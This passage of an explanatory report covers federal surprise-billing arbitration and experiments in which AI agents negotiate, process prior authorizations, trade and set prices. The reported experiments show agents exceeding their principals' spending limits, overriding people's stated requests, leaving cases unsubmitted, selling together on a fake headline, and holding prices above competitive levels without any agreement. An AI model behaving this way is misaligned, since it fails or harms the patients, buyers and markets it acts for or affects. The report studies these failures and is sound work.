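The arbitrators later caught up surprisingly well. The number of disputes closed doubled from 1.37 million in 2024 to 2.8 million in 2025. The share of payment decisions made within 30 business days rose from 37% in the first half of 2025 to 62% in the second. Officials credit better guidance, additional arbitrators, automatic checks that block some ineligible filings, and pauses on new cases for the most backlogged arbitrators. The two arbitrators certified in 2025 received no disputes until September, so the existing companies must have handled most of the cases.

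Arbitrators had a good reason to expand because they earn a fee for each decision. An appeals department costs the insurer money, so the recovery in arbitration is weak evidence that insurers would hire enough reviewers to handle a flood of appeals.

The recovery may also be fragile. In July 2025 arbitrators closed about 50,000 more disputes than they received, but over the next five months combined they closed only about 28,000 more. Filings grew by 16% from the first half of 2025 to the second. Another 16% rise would bring them to about 1.59 million over six months, 10% more than arbitrators closed in the second half of 2025.

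### Insurers that didn't reply and disputes that didn't qualify

If one side fails to make an offer or pay its fees on time, the arbitrator must choose the other side's offer. Such defaults decided 22% of cases in the first half of 2025 and 17% in the second, and providers won about 90% of them. By that count, providers won nearly 400,000 disputes in 2025 because the insurer missed one of these deadlines.

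In the federal process, it was usually insurers that lost by missing deadlines, not small practices as earlier sections predicted. UnitedHealthcare, Blue Cross Blue Shield of Texas and Aetna together faced more than half of all disputes in early 2025. Insurers may have been overwhelmed, or may have decided that many disputes weren't worth answering. Providers won only 57% of defaults in 2023, before the number of disputes rose so high. The Congressional Research Service sees the later increase in that share as a sign that insurers were disengaging, but does not establish why.

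In the second half of 2025, providers also won 84% of the decisions that did not involve a default, so defaults do not explain their high success rate.

The number of ineligible disputes is harder to establish. Arbitrators rejected about 69% of disputes as ineligible in the first months of 2022 and 19% in late 2025. Common reasons were that a state law applied instead or that the filer had not waited out the cooling-off period the law requires before the same party can file again over the same service. In late 2025 insurers contested the eligibility of 42% of disputes, and in a survey by two of their trade associations they judged 39% ineligible, according to *No Surprises Act IDR Disputes* (DeFreitas, 2025).

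Neither side's count is neutral. CMS's *Federal Independent Dispute Resolution Operations Final Rule* (2026) acknowledges that arbitrators often receive nothing for checking eligibility unless the case goes ahead. That gives them a reason to accept doubtful cases, while insurers save money whenever an arbitrator rejects one. Even by the lower count, more than 250,000 ineligible disputes took up arbitrators' time in six months, and CMS considers eligibility checks the main cause of delay.

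### The lawsuits against high-volume filers

Several insurers have accused the largest filers of fraud. Blue Cross Blue Shield of Texas alleged in its *Complaint* (2025) that HaloMD had falsely certified tens of thousands of services as eligible. According to the complaint, HaloMD sought payment for the same services in both the federal and the Texas systems more than 5,400 times, although no service can qualify for both. The insurer also alleged that HaloMD won awards in more than 34,000 disputes that it had filed over 50 days late.

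In a Virginia case that Hoadley and colleagues describe, Anthem alleged that 943 of the 954 disputes SCP Health filed on a single day were ineligible. Anthem still lost 329 of the disputes, which cost it $340,000 in extra payments and $182,000 in fees. In June 2026 another insurer, Highmark, accused HaloMD and a client of fabricating negotiation documents, according to the Becker's article *Highmark sues HaloMD, provider group over No Surprises ‘exploitation’*.

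HaloMD rejects these accusations. In its *Motion to Dismiss* (2025), filed in an Ohio case, HaloMD argued that its disputes could not be baseless because Anthem acknowledged that HaloMD won a substantial share of them. That argument is weaker than it looks, because the insurers' complaint is that arbitrators accept cases they should reject. HaloMD called the insurers' suits "lawfare" in its *Reply re Motion to Dismiss* (2025), filed in a Georgia case. HaloMD's chief executive, Scott LaRoque, told TechTarget that Anthem was trying to bully providers into accepting unsustainable rates.

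Judges in California, Florida, Texas, Pennsylvania and Georgia dismissed insurers' suits against HaloMD or other providers between April and July 2026, so no trial has tested the allegations in those cases. By law, courts can review an arbitrator's decision only in narrow circumstances, such as fraud. The Georgia judge wrote that arbitrators had already decided whether each service was eligible, according to Healthcare Dive's *Judge tosses another No Surprises lawsuit against HaloMD* (2026). The Florida judge accepted that Aetna had adequately alleged fraudulent claims by Radiology Partners, but dismissed the case because Aetna had known of the conduct and had not raised it during arbitration, according to Georgetown University's O'Neill Institute. Anthem has appealed the California decision, and its parent company said it would appeal the Georgia one.

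If these rulings stand, insurers will have to catch almost every ineligible dispute during the arbitration itself. That is hard for a company facing thousands of filings a day, and the person it must convince works for a firm that earns more if the dispute goes ahead. Providers have a similar complaint about the courts, because most judges who have considered the question have ruled that providers cannot sue under the Act to collect awards that insurers haven't paid.

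### What the state systems do differently

Several states run their own systems for out-of-network bills, and most receive far fewer disputes than the federal process. Virginia's system handled 252 between May 2024 and May 2025, while more than 34,000 disputes from Virginia went to the federal process in roughly the same period. Providers won 45% of the state cases, compared with 85% of federal cases nationwide in 2024. Anthem credits Virginia's explicit limits and the guidance from state officials, though it made that argument in its lawsuit against SCP Health.

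The systems also cover different patients. Disputes over self-funded employer plans, which state insurance law generally doesn't cover, usually go to the federal process. That could make the federal caseload several times larger, but probably not 135 times larger. Differences in the services in dispute, the evidence arbitrators consider and the companies that file could all contribute, but no study appears to have separated their effects.

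In other states, local arbitration doesn't seem to produce balanced results or low volume by itself. Providers won about 60% of cases in Washington, 66% in New Jersey and 81% in New York, which is close to the federal rate. The Texas system received more than 500,000 disputes in its latest reporting year, though about two-thirds were settled during the 30-day negotiation period without a decision.

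Texas also produced 36% of the main group of federal disputes in 2024, more than the next six states combined. Heavy filing in both systems suggests that the number of disputes depends on the presence of experienced bulk filers as well as on the rules. Virginia's limits may work well at 252 cases a year, but that doesn't show whether they would still work if one company filed 2,000 disputes a day.

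## What goes wrong when AI agents negotiate with each other?

Experiments can directly test how software behaves when it faces other software, which the arbitration data on bulk filing do not show. Since 2025, researchers have had AI agents bargain over homes, used furniture and supply contracts, share a clinic's calendar, and handle both sides of a prior authorization request. Each agent works for a principal, the person or company whose interests it should serve. In simple bargaining, recent agents nearly always reach a deal, though the terms are sometimes poor for a principal. They have done far worse at prior authorization, which is long and rule-bound.

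### The cost of having the weaker agent

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models buy and sell 50 real products, including electronics, vehicles and homes. Both agents knew the retail price, but only the seller's agent knew the wholesale cost and only the buyer's agent knew the buyer's budget. Every model bargained against every other and against itself at five budget levels, for a total of about 20,000 negotiations.

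To estimate how much money a weak agent loses, the researchers looked at 39 cases in which every pairing they compared reached a deal. The baseline used DeepSeek-R1, one of the stronger models, as both buyer and seller. When GPT-3.5 or a small Qwen model replaced it as the buyer, the buyer paid 1% to 2% more. When one of those models replaced it as the seller, the price fell by 7% to 14%. The seller's profit would fall by a larger percentage, since its costs stay the same. If an item costs the seller $80 and normally sells for $100, a 14% lower price cuts the profit from $20 to $6. The average payment was about $1.4 million, so expensive homes dominate these percentages, and the effect on a $200 medical bill could be quite different.

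GPT-3.5 was already outdated in 2025, but a similar gap appeared between newer models in Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), a marketplace for 69 of the company's employees. Claude, Anthropic's model, interviewed each person about what they wanted to buy and sell, and their agents then traded with nobody checking the deals. The company ran four versions of the market at once. In two, everyone had the large Opus 4.5 model, and in the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Opus 4.5 or the smaller Haiku 4.5. In the one version whose deals the employees carried out, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

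For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as the seller and paid $2.45 less as the buyer. The average price was about $20, so the differences were 12% to 13%. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no statistically significant difference.

People with the weaker agent generally didn't notice their disadvantage. Participants rated the two models' deals as almost equally fair, and 11 of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other preferred their Haiku results. These were volunteers trading small items with colleagues, and Anthropic has an interest in showing that its larger model is worth paying for. Still, a patient who loses an appeal would find the disadvantage even harder to notice because she sees only one result, while an insurer that handles thousands of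 appeals can compare agents and switch.

However, a more capable model does not always win, so general test scores are an unreliable guide to which agent will bargain well. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations between agents built on nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. The buyer knew whether demand for a product was high or low, the seller did not, and they had up to ten rounds to agree on a quantity and a total payment. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 took 52% of the joint profit when it bought from the weaker GPT-5-mini, while GPT-5-mini took only 35% when it bought from GPT-5.2. But Alibaba's best model, Qwen3-Max, kept just 27% of the profit when it sold to OpenAI's and Google's best models.

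Impatience mattered more than the choice of model. The researchers told both agents how much value each side lost with every extra round. In pairings of OpenAI models, buyers took about 67% of the profit when only the seller was in a hurry and 26% when only the buyer was. In a claims dispute, the patient waiting for back surgery is in a hurry and the insurer usually isn't. Her agent has to disclose the urgency to get a faster decision, but if the two agents then bargain over what the insurer will cover, that disclosure could weaken her position.

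### Broken spending limits

Zhu and colleagues told buyers' agents to reject any price above the budget and sellers' agents to reject any price below cost. They set some budgets below the seller's cost, so that the only correct result in those cases was no deal. Depending on the model, buyers' agents exceeded the budget at an overall rate of 0.4% to 12%, and sellers' agents sold at a loss at a rate of 0.3% to 8%. *The Art of the Automated Negotiation*, an article from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, describes a buyer who hoped to spend $500 on an iPhone but whose agent agreed to pay $900.

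Other agents overpaid without breaking a limit. Some buyers' agents revealed their large budgets early, and the sellers' agents then asked for more than the retail price. A clinic that tells its agent the lowest payment it would accept runs a similar risk.

Liang and Xu's results suggest that newer models rarely break such limits. In their simulation, the buyer resells each unit for $60. A buyer who pays $2,600 for 60 units but expects to sell only 40 can expect to lose about $200. The agents had the figures to calculate this and instructions to reject any contract with an expected loss.

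| Model, bargaining with itself | Money-losing contracts |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 36.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 20.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.9% |
| GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-32B | 0.6% |
| GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Max | 0.0% |

GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B are the only models in the table that do not reason through a problem before answering. They are also the oldest, so the study can't separate the effect of reasoning from that of general progress. The three top models made no such mistake in 720 negotiations, but the true rate could still be as high as about 0.4%, or 4,000 bad agreements per million negotiations.

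### Deals that leave both sides worse off

When one side overpays, the other gains, but some agreements serve neither principal. In Liang and Xu's simulation, sellers' agents that made the first offer proposed about 60 units on average, halfway between the 40 units that suit low demand and the 80 that suit high demand. If a buyer with high demand accepts 60, the two sides together make about $1,800 instead of $2,160, and no change in price can recover the difference. Losses from poor terms and failed deals have also shrunk, from 9% of the possible joint profit for the oldest group of models to about 1% for the top models, not counting the cost of delay.

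A missing fact can spoil a deal even when the price is good. In Project Deal, an agent bought its user the exact snowboard he already owned. Claims agents could make a more serious mistake. Suppose the two agents don't know that the surgery patient has already tried physiotherapy, and they settle on another six weeks of it. The insurer pays for treatment that is unlikely to help, and the patient still needs the operation.

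### Negotiations that drag on

In Zhu and colleagues' tests, some buyers' agents kept asking for discounts after the seller had stated a final price, until the negotiation hit its 30-round limit. Weaker models with low budgets did this most.

An agent's instructions also affect whether it reaches a deal. In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025) invited 278 people to compete by writing instructions for agents, which then negotiated 180,098 times over furniture prices, an apartment lease and a job offer. Walsh, in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, reports that the competition took place in February 2025 and used OpenAI models.

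Agents with warm instructions reached significantly more deals and so did better overall. But among completed deals, warm agents earned less than cold ones in the lease and job negotiations. Agents with forceful instructions claimed more value, but their conversations were longer, and long conversations more often ended without a deal. The researchers did not assign warmth at random, so people who wrote warm instructions may also have written instructions that were better in other ways.

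Each of these negotiations happened only once, whereas a hospital and an insurer deal with each other every day. Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, told Walsh that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives, because that side may keep negotiating however badly the other behaves. A patient with one insurer is in much the same position.

Newer models rarely deadlocked in Liang and Xu's study. The top models reached a deal every time but took 3.25 rounds on average, compared with 2.75 for the oldest group and 1.25 for perfectly rational negotiators. An extra round could take days in a dispute where a person must review each reply.

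### Prior authorization with an agent on each side

None of those experiments involved medical rules. *χ-Bench*, also known as CHI-Bench (Chen, Metelski and colleagues, 2026), presents a simulation that does, with 20 health care apps, 50 simulated patients and a handbook of 1,290 documents. Of its 75 tasks, 25 involve requesting prior authorization on behalf of a clinic, 25 reviewing requests on behalf of an insurer, and 25 coordinating care for high-risk patients.

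In the main test, one agent works on one side of the case, and the two sides do not face each other. If the task requires a call between the patient's doctor and the insurer's doctor, a separate AI model plays the other doctor. The best of 30 combinations of model and software completed 28% of the tasks correctly.

A smaller test put GPT-5.5 agents on both sides of 23 cases, one working for the clinic and the other for the insurer. GPT-5.5 had passed 30.4% of these cases when it handled only the clinic's side, but none passed with agents on both sides. In 18 cases the agents never finished the decision by the insurer's medical director, and in two the clinic's agent never submitted the request. Five cases required a call between the doctors, and neither agent asked for one.

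None of the 23 two-sided cases passed, but this is weaker evidence than it seems that the agents made each other worse. A case passed only if both sides did everything right. GPT-5.5 passed 32% of the insurer tasks in the main test, so even if the agents had no effect on each other, only about 10% of two-sided cases would pass, or about two of the 23. With one attempt at each case, none would pass roughly one time in ten by chance. The expected pass rate is probably even lower, because many of the insurer tasks started partway through a review and a complete review is probably harder. The agents mostly failed by leaving their own work unfinished, not by arguing, which would leave a patient's request unanswered.

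Large caseloads caused a similar failure. When the researchers gave GPT-5.5 all 25 of the clinic's cases in one session, its success rate fell from 29% to 8%. It worked on most of the cases but submitted no requests. The few successes probably came from cases where the right step was to gather more evidence first.

CHI-Bench measures whether agents handle a case correctly, not which side gains, so it can't show how much a stronger agent would help a clinic or an insurer. No one appears to have published results on the two-sided test for the models OpenAI has released since GPT-5.5.

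### One agent each or one shared agent

Agents can also get in each other's way when their principals are not opponents. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied people who share something limited, such as a computing budget or a calendar. It compared a single agent serving everybody with a team of agents, one for each person, that could message each other. The comparison covered 77 scenarios across four settings and used five recent models, usually with 20 runs of each arrangement per scenario. The teams did worse overall in every setting.

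In one setting, a clinic was fully booked. To fit in an urgent patient in time, an agent had to move a routine patient and find that person a new appointment. The table shows how often the agents managed both.

| Model | Facts in one call: shared agent | Facts in one call: separate agents | Facts over several calls: shared agent | Facts over several calls: separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 83.3% | 71.1% | 84.6% | 70.2% |
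| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88.7% | 85.2% | 59.6% | 44.8% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 96.8% | 92.8% | 92.6% | 56.9% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 89.9% | 89.6% | 70.2% | 44.9% |
| Qwen3.8-max | 92.1% | 82.5% | 76.3% | 67.9% |

For most of the models, the gap was much wider when information about a patient arrived over several calls. Missing facts were only part of the problem, because in 80% of the cases in that group where the Opus 5 team failed to book a patient in time, one of the agents had all the facts by the end. Opus 5 agents often offered a later day instead of moving a routine patient. When the researchers told the agents to insist on a same-day visit, act on information from relatives and finish the booking before ending the call, the team's success rate across all the clinic scenarios rose from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the shared agent's 84.3%.

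In another setting, groups placed a joint food order or travel booking, and one person had a special request. The agent that placed the order almost always received the request, but in a third to a half of cases it ordered before reading the message. Blocking the order until the agent had read its messages fixed 73% of the failed Opus 5 runs, while rerunning them without the block fixed 46%. An insurer's agent could make the same mistake by denying a claim when it has received the missing test result but not read it.

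Newer models also still disregard people's wishes. In 65% to 77% of team runs in this setting, depending on the model, at least one agent changed the order against the special request, for example by removing an item. This differs from breaking a spending limit because the agent usually overrode the wishes of another agent's principal. The finding suggests that good results on numerical limits won't carry over to every kind of instruction.

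The nearest equivalent in insurance is many patients' agents competing for the same reviewers' time. A shared agent could help there only if a neutral party ran it. The insurer is the obvious candidate to run it, but it isn't neutral because it saves money when it refuses claims. These results therefore do not support letting the insurer's agent act for patients as well.

### What a claims dispute adds

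In a price negotiation, any price between the seller's cost and the buyer's limit is acceptable, but in a claims dispute, the policy may already settle who is right. If the surgery patient's plan covers her operation, she is owed the full coverage it promises, and an agent that quickly agrees to half has failed her. Paying half is also wrong if the plan excludes the operation. An experiment that counted completed deals would record both settlements as successes.

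A tendency to meet in the middle could therefore do more harm in claims than in trade. Liang and Xu calculated how perfectly rational negotiators would divide the profit. When the buyer was in much more of a hurry than the seller, the buyer should have received about 13%, but the agents gave it 40%. When the seller was in more of a hurry, the buyer should have received about 91% but got 71%. A more even split may seem fair in a supply contract, but in medical claims the same tendency would underpay valid claims and overpay invalid ones. None of these experiments tested whether the tendency carries over to claims.

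Claims agents also have to apply written rules to a medical record. In one CHI-Bench task, the insurer's agent must check nine criteria before approving an overnight sleep study, including whether the patient has had symptoms for at least 30 days. It must cite the policy and find the evidence in the patient's chart. If the chart shows symptoms for 18 months, the patient meets that requirement however well the other side argues. Agents often make mistakes in this work that a friendlier tone or a tougher opening offer would not fix. Of the 5,886 failed runs that Chen and colleagues analyzed, 35% failed because of poor medical or procedural judgment and 13% mainly because the agent misread the policy.

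In Liang and Xu's simulation, both sides got nothing if they failed to agree, whereas in a claims dispute the denial usually stands, which suits the insurer unless the patient appeals. The closest real-world match to these experiments is the price negotiation before federal arbitration. But providers win most arbitration decisions, so a doctor's agent would have little reason to accept a low offer, however skilled the insurer's agent was.

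## What happens when many agents run on the same few models?

The negotiation experiments tested only a few agents at a time. A large insurer's agent could handle thousands of requests a day, and thousands of patients and clinics could respond with agents built on the same few language models. These agents would tend to make correlated errors, which many agents make at the same time because they share models, data or instructions. Even without an agreement to do so, competing companies' agents might also settle into behavior that benefits the companies and costs everyone else money.

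### One error repeated a thousand times

Suppose 1,000 patients each request a treatment that the same clause of their plan covers. If a different reviewer decides each request independently, with a 2% chance of wrongly denying it, about 20 patients will get a wrong denial. The number will nearly always be between 10 and 30.

If 1,000 copies of a model that misreads 2% of policy clauses replace the reviewers, either all 1,000 patients get a wrong denial or none do, depending on whether the model misreads this clause. The average over many clauses is still 20 wrong denials, so both systems are 98% accurate.

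Appeals widen the difference. A second independent reviewer with the same 2% error rate would usually uphold one or none of the 20 wrong denials, while another copy of the model would uphold all 1,000 of the model's wrong denials.

Copies of the same language model can give different answers to the same question. Researchers use a correlation to measure how much two reviewers' errors overlap. It is 0 when the errors are unrelated and 1 when they match perfectly. In tests of small models on estimation questions, *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found a correlation of 0.91 between two answers from the same model and 0.59 between answers from different models. Switching to another model therefore removed only part of the overlap.

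### How often different models make the same mistake

The most useful evidence for insurance claims comes from tests of models judging other models' work. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested how well GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 could pick the better of two answers. Each model was right 91% to 93% of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56, so when one model was wrong, each of the others was also wrong about 60% of the time. If their errors in reading insurance policies were as correlated, an appeal reviewer running on a different AI company's model would often repeat the first model's misreading.

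Under a standard formula, n judges with an average error correlation of ρ provide about as much information as n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent judges. These three judges are therefore equivalent to 3/2.12, or about 1.4, independent ones. Even 1,000 judges with the same correlation would provide less information than two independent ones.

Better models do not necessarily solve the problem. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied more than 350 models and found that the more accurate ones erred more alike, even when they came from different companies. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random guessing. When Hossain and colleagues adjusted for question difficulty, the correlation among the leading models barely changed on one set of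 questions and fell slightly on another. This suggests that good models do not err alike simply because they miss only the hardest questions.

Answering legal questions is closer to reading an insurance policy. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote gave no way to tell which one.

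In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave 330 math problems to 67 models from 21 providers, and all 67 were wrong on 17 of the problems (5.2%). Based on the correlations between pairs of models, they would all be expected to fail on only about 2%. Seventeen is a small count, though, and some of these apparent shared failures could be errors in the answer key.

How much models' errors overlap varies greatly with the task. On 62 questions in *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), the errors of the two best models, Claude and Gemini, had a correlation of only 0.12, while those of a group of weaker models averaged 0.90. People also share mistakes, but usually fewer. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 among three models' forecasting errors and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Claims reviewers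 who follow the same manual may well make more similar errors than forecasters do.

It is unclear how many insurers depend on the same models. The closest figure is for UK financial firms. In a late 2024 survey, the three largest model providers accounted for over 40% of use among these firms, according to the advocacy group Better Markets.

### A fake headline in a simulated market

A shared reaction is more dangerous when each agent's action affects the others. Wang and Saxena (2026) tested this in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* They first recorded how language models trade, then put hundreds of agents that trade the same way into a simulated market.

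The three models were OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, deepseek-v4-flash and Google's gemini-3.5-flash. Each received 108 market descriptions three times. In each description, the model held 300 shares of a company and had to buy, sell or hold. Half of the descriptions included an unsourced headline about an SEC investigation into the company's accounts. DeepSeek and Gemini sold every time this headline appeared, and Luna sold 77% of the time. When the models sold, they sold all or nearly all of their shares.

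Without the headline, the models behaved differently from one another. Luna never traded. DeepSeek usually sold after a large fall if it was already losing money. Gemini often bought after a fall, but sometimes sold if it was losing money.

Wang and Saxena also tested the models on four hoaxes that had moved real markets. All three models sold every time on a fake press release that cut Emulex's market value by $2.2 billion in 2000. Luna almost always held its shares after a false 2013 tweet from the Associated Press's hacked account and a false 2023 report of an explosion at the Pentagon, usually explaining that the news needed confirmation. DeepSeek and Gemini nearly always sold on both. But when the tweet named Barack Obama, Gemini sold only 28% of the time and often recognized the hoax. When the name was replaced with "the President", it sold 96% of the time. Gemini had apparently recalled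 the old hoax rather than evaluated the claim, which would not help it with a new one.

The simulated market traded one stock, worth $100, for an hour. Ordinary investors bought when the price fell below $100 and sold when it rose above it. Each AI agent held 300 shares and made a decision every four minutes, the interval that Wang and Saxena had measured for a popular trading agent. They counted a fall of at least 5% as a flash crash and ran the simulation 50 times at each setting.

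After the fake headline, 100 DeepSeek agents caused a crash in 2% of runs, 150 in 30% and 200 in 92%. The results for the other two models were within eight percentage points of these. With 300 agents or more, every run ended in a crash, whichever model the agents used.

Two hundred agents held only 60,000 shares. If a seller without AI sold twice as many in the same market over ten minutes, the price would fall by 2.6%. The agents pushed the price down further because they all sold their whole holdings within four minutes, faster than the ordinary investors could buy.

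The table compares the fake headline with that 120,000-share sale and a larger sale meant to resemble the 2010 crash, neither of which involved false news. It shows the deepest fall in price for each event, averaged over the runs.

| Event | No AI agents | 400 Luna agents | 400 Gemini agents | 400 DeepSeek agents | 400 agents with automatic halts and loss limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake headline | 0.1% | 9.6% | 9.5% | 9.6% | 1.1% |
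| Sale of 120,000 shares | 2.6% | 2.6% | 4.6% | 6.7% | 2.6% |
| Crash like that of 2010 | 9.2% | 9.2% | 10.8% | 17.3% | 9.2% |

The models differed most when nobody was trying to deceive them. DeepSeek agents nearly doubled the large crash because they sold as the price fell, while Luna agents made no difference. Mixing the three models therefore reduced the damage from that crash, but it did not help against the fake headline because all three models sold in response to it. In runs with the headline, a mix of 200 agents crashed the market 92% of the time, about as often as 200 copies of one model.

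### Which safeguards worked

US exchanges pause trading in a large stock when its price stays too far from its recent average. No such pause occurred in 300 headline runs with 200 or 400 agents. The average covered the previous five minutes, and the agents' selling lasted about four minutes, so the average fell along with the price.

Two controls outside the language model removed nearly all of the agents' effect. The first froze new orders for ten minutes after a sharp fall, and the second stopped any agent from trading once it had lost 3% of its position. The freeze accounted for most of the reduction after the fake headline, because the agents placed their first orders before they had lost anything. It also caused false alarms, with Gemini agents triggering it 2.4 times in an average calm hour.

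A loss limit can backfire if it makes agents sell instead of making them stop trading. When Wang and Saxena tested limits that forced agents to sell, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 runs, because each forced sale pushed other agents past their limits. Hedge funds probably did the same to each other in August 2007. None of the 15 published trading-agent designs that Wang and Saxena reviewed describes a way to halt trading without first querying the language model.

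### What a simulated market leaves out

The number of agents needed for a crash depends on the researchers' choices. Their market resembled the market for a thinly traded stock. When they made it five times deeper, it took 1,500 agents for a crash to be certain. That is about 1% of the accounts that let AI agents trade at the brokerage Robinhood, but all 1,500 would have to own the same stock.

Timing mattered even more. When each agent decided on its own schedule, every one to ten minutes, 400 agents crashed the market in just 13% of headline runs, though 600 still did in 97%. Real agents don't share a clock, so this setup is probably more realistic. Giving agents different instructions also helped. When the researchers told some to act as long-term savers and others as day traders, 200 DeepSeek agents caused a crash in only 4% of headline runs, but 400 still caused one every time.

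The simulation also had no market makers who could withdraw or human traders who could recognize a hoax and buy. Its ordinary investors always knew the stock was worth $100, so a quick recovery was built in. The agents could not look for a second source, though Luna's answers suggest it might have done so if it could. The study did not test the strongest models available today. It is good evidence that a shared reaction can cause a crash that no agent intends, but weak evidence of how likely such a crash is in a real market.

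### How programs can stop competing without an agreement

Agents on the same side can also cause harm by competing less. Economists call it collusion when rivals hold back to keep their profits high. *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, Goldstein's 2026 paper for the European Central Bank (ECB), argues that trading programs can learn to do this without communicating or intending to. The evidence comes from simulations in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025).

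In the simulations, several traders know what an asset is worth. A trader who buys a lot of it when it is cheap makes money, but also pushes up the price and reduces the other traders' profits. A cartel would agree to buy less. Simple learning programs took the traders' place. Each program kept a table of the profit it expected from each action in each situation. It usually chose the action with the highest expected profit, sometimes tried another, and updated the table with the result. The programs could not message each other.

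The programs still earned more than traders who competed with each other would, for one of two reasons. When others did little random trading, each program learned that trading aggressively moved the price too far and led its rivals to trade aggressively too, which hurt everyone's profits. They all held back to avoid that response.

When there was a lot of random trading, the programs came to trade lightly because of a flaw in how they learned. Suppose heavy trading either earns $40 or loses $20, for an average gain of $10, while light trading always earns $6. After a few unlucky rounds, a program may estimate that heavy trading earns less than $6 and switch to light trading. It then rarely tries heavy trading again, so its estimate stays too low. After a few lucky rounds, a program keeps trading heavily and soon corrects its estimate. Over time, all the programs give up heavy trading, and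 each gains because its rivals have done the same. Goldstein calls the first mechanism "artificial intelligence" and this one "artificial stupidity".

All the programs used the same algorithm with identical settings. Dou and colleagues write that this uniformity helps produce collusion but is not essential, and that firms could end up with such uniformity by building on similar models. Goldstein considers the results credible for real markets because a program cannot detect whether it is in an experiment. That is too optimistic, because the rest of the market was also simulated and the programs are far simpler than agents built on language models.

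Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that collusion requires an agreement. Whether there was an agreement matters in court, because regulators have traditionally looked for evidence of communication or intent, but the people on the other side of the trade lose the same money either way.

### When language models set prices

Language model agents can also keep prices high, but the effect depends heavily on the setup. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) had agents built on DeepSeek-R1 sell competing products over many rounds. Two agents told to maximize long-term profit set prices 22% above the competitive level. The markup fell to 10% when one of them pursued only immediate profit, and to 7% when one had less data on its rival's prices. With three agents maximizing long-term profit, it rose to 36%, but with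 five it dropped to 3%. Pairing a large model with a smaller one made almost no difference.

The way a company sets up its agent also matters, and a regulator who examined only the model would miss its effect. In simulations reported in *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026), most ordinary learning programs ended up near competitive prices, though some needed millions of rounds. Language models that saw the full history of their rivals' prices and chose a new price every round could keep prices high. Those that worked from summaries and only occasionally changed their strategy moved toward competitive prices when they faced each other.

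Keppo and colleagues cite a 2024 study of real markets by Assad and others, which found that pricing algorithms raised profit margins only where all local competitors used them.

### One misread clause at several insurers

Suppose the back surgery patient's plan requires six months of "conservative treatment", which includes injections as well as physiotherapy. A model that counts only physiotherapy would wrongly conclude that every patient who had injections instead fails to meet the requirement. If other insurers' plans use the same wording, their agents could make the same mistake, so a patient who changed insurers could run into it again.

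It is an inference that a shared model could lead several insurers to wrongly deny the same treatment. Researchers have documented different models choosing the same wrong answers to legal questions, but there appears to be no documented case of such denials. The nearest example, the lawsuit against UnitedHealth, concerns only one company. According to Better Markets, the families allege that the insurer used a model it knew to be wrong 90% of the time. That figure would be misleading if it counted only denials that patients had appealed.

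Even if an error of this kind were common, it would not spread the way the simulated crash did, because claims have no shared price. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (Gong, 2026), a theoretical paper, argues that AI's effect on a whole market depends on how similar the agents are and how closely their actions are linked. Claims agents could be just as similar as trading agents, but the closest link between their actions is the medical record. Wang and Saxena compare that record to an order book because later readers rely on earlier entries. A mistaken entry could stay in one patient's record for years without affecting anyone else.

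Shared errors could also favor the claimant. Kim and colleagues found that a model grading another model's answers accepts wrong ones that match its own mistakes. If a clinic's agent and an insurer's approval software run on the same model, a request based on a misreading could pass both. No one has documented this in claims, and it would be hard to notice because nobody appeals an approval.

### One appeal template sent by thousands

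If thousands of agents use the same model to appeal the same kind of denial, their letters may all contain the same argument. A good argument could expose a faulty rule within days, but a bad one, such as a citation of an outdated guideline, would weaken thousands of appeals at once. The insurer might then write a rule to reject every letter of that type, including those from patients with strong cases.

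Federal arbitration records show bulk filing by a few companies, but not a flood of nearly identical letters from separate AI agents. The simulated market suggests that timing would matter here too. Patients in private plans have 180 days to appeal, which spreads out their letters. If agents all filed on the day of the denial, reviewers would face the whole batch at once.

### Similar denial rates without an agreement

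Insurers' systems could in theory learn to deny claims at similar rates. An insurer that approves more care may attract more members, which gives its rivals a reason to approve more too. If all insurers are equally strict, patients gain little by switching, and each insurer keeps more of its premiums.

This is the most speculative of the possible failures. The approval software that insurers have described learns from clinicians' past decisions, not from trial and error over profits. Insurers also see little of each other's behavior beyond yearly prior authorization figures, and simulated programs often need thousands of rounds to learn. The flawed learning that Goldstein calls artificial stupidity would not require insurers to watch each other. A system rewarded for savings might approve more of an expensive treatment in a month when costs happened to jump, and never do so again. Nobody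 has shown that an insurer runs such a system.

Similar denial rates would not prove collusion, because insurers may apply similar guidelines to similar patients. UnitedHealth's unusually high denial rate suggests that the largest insurers' rates have not converged.

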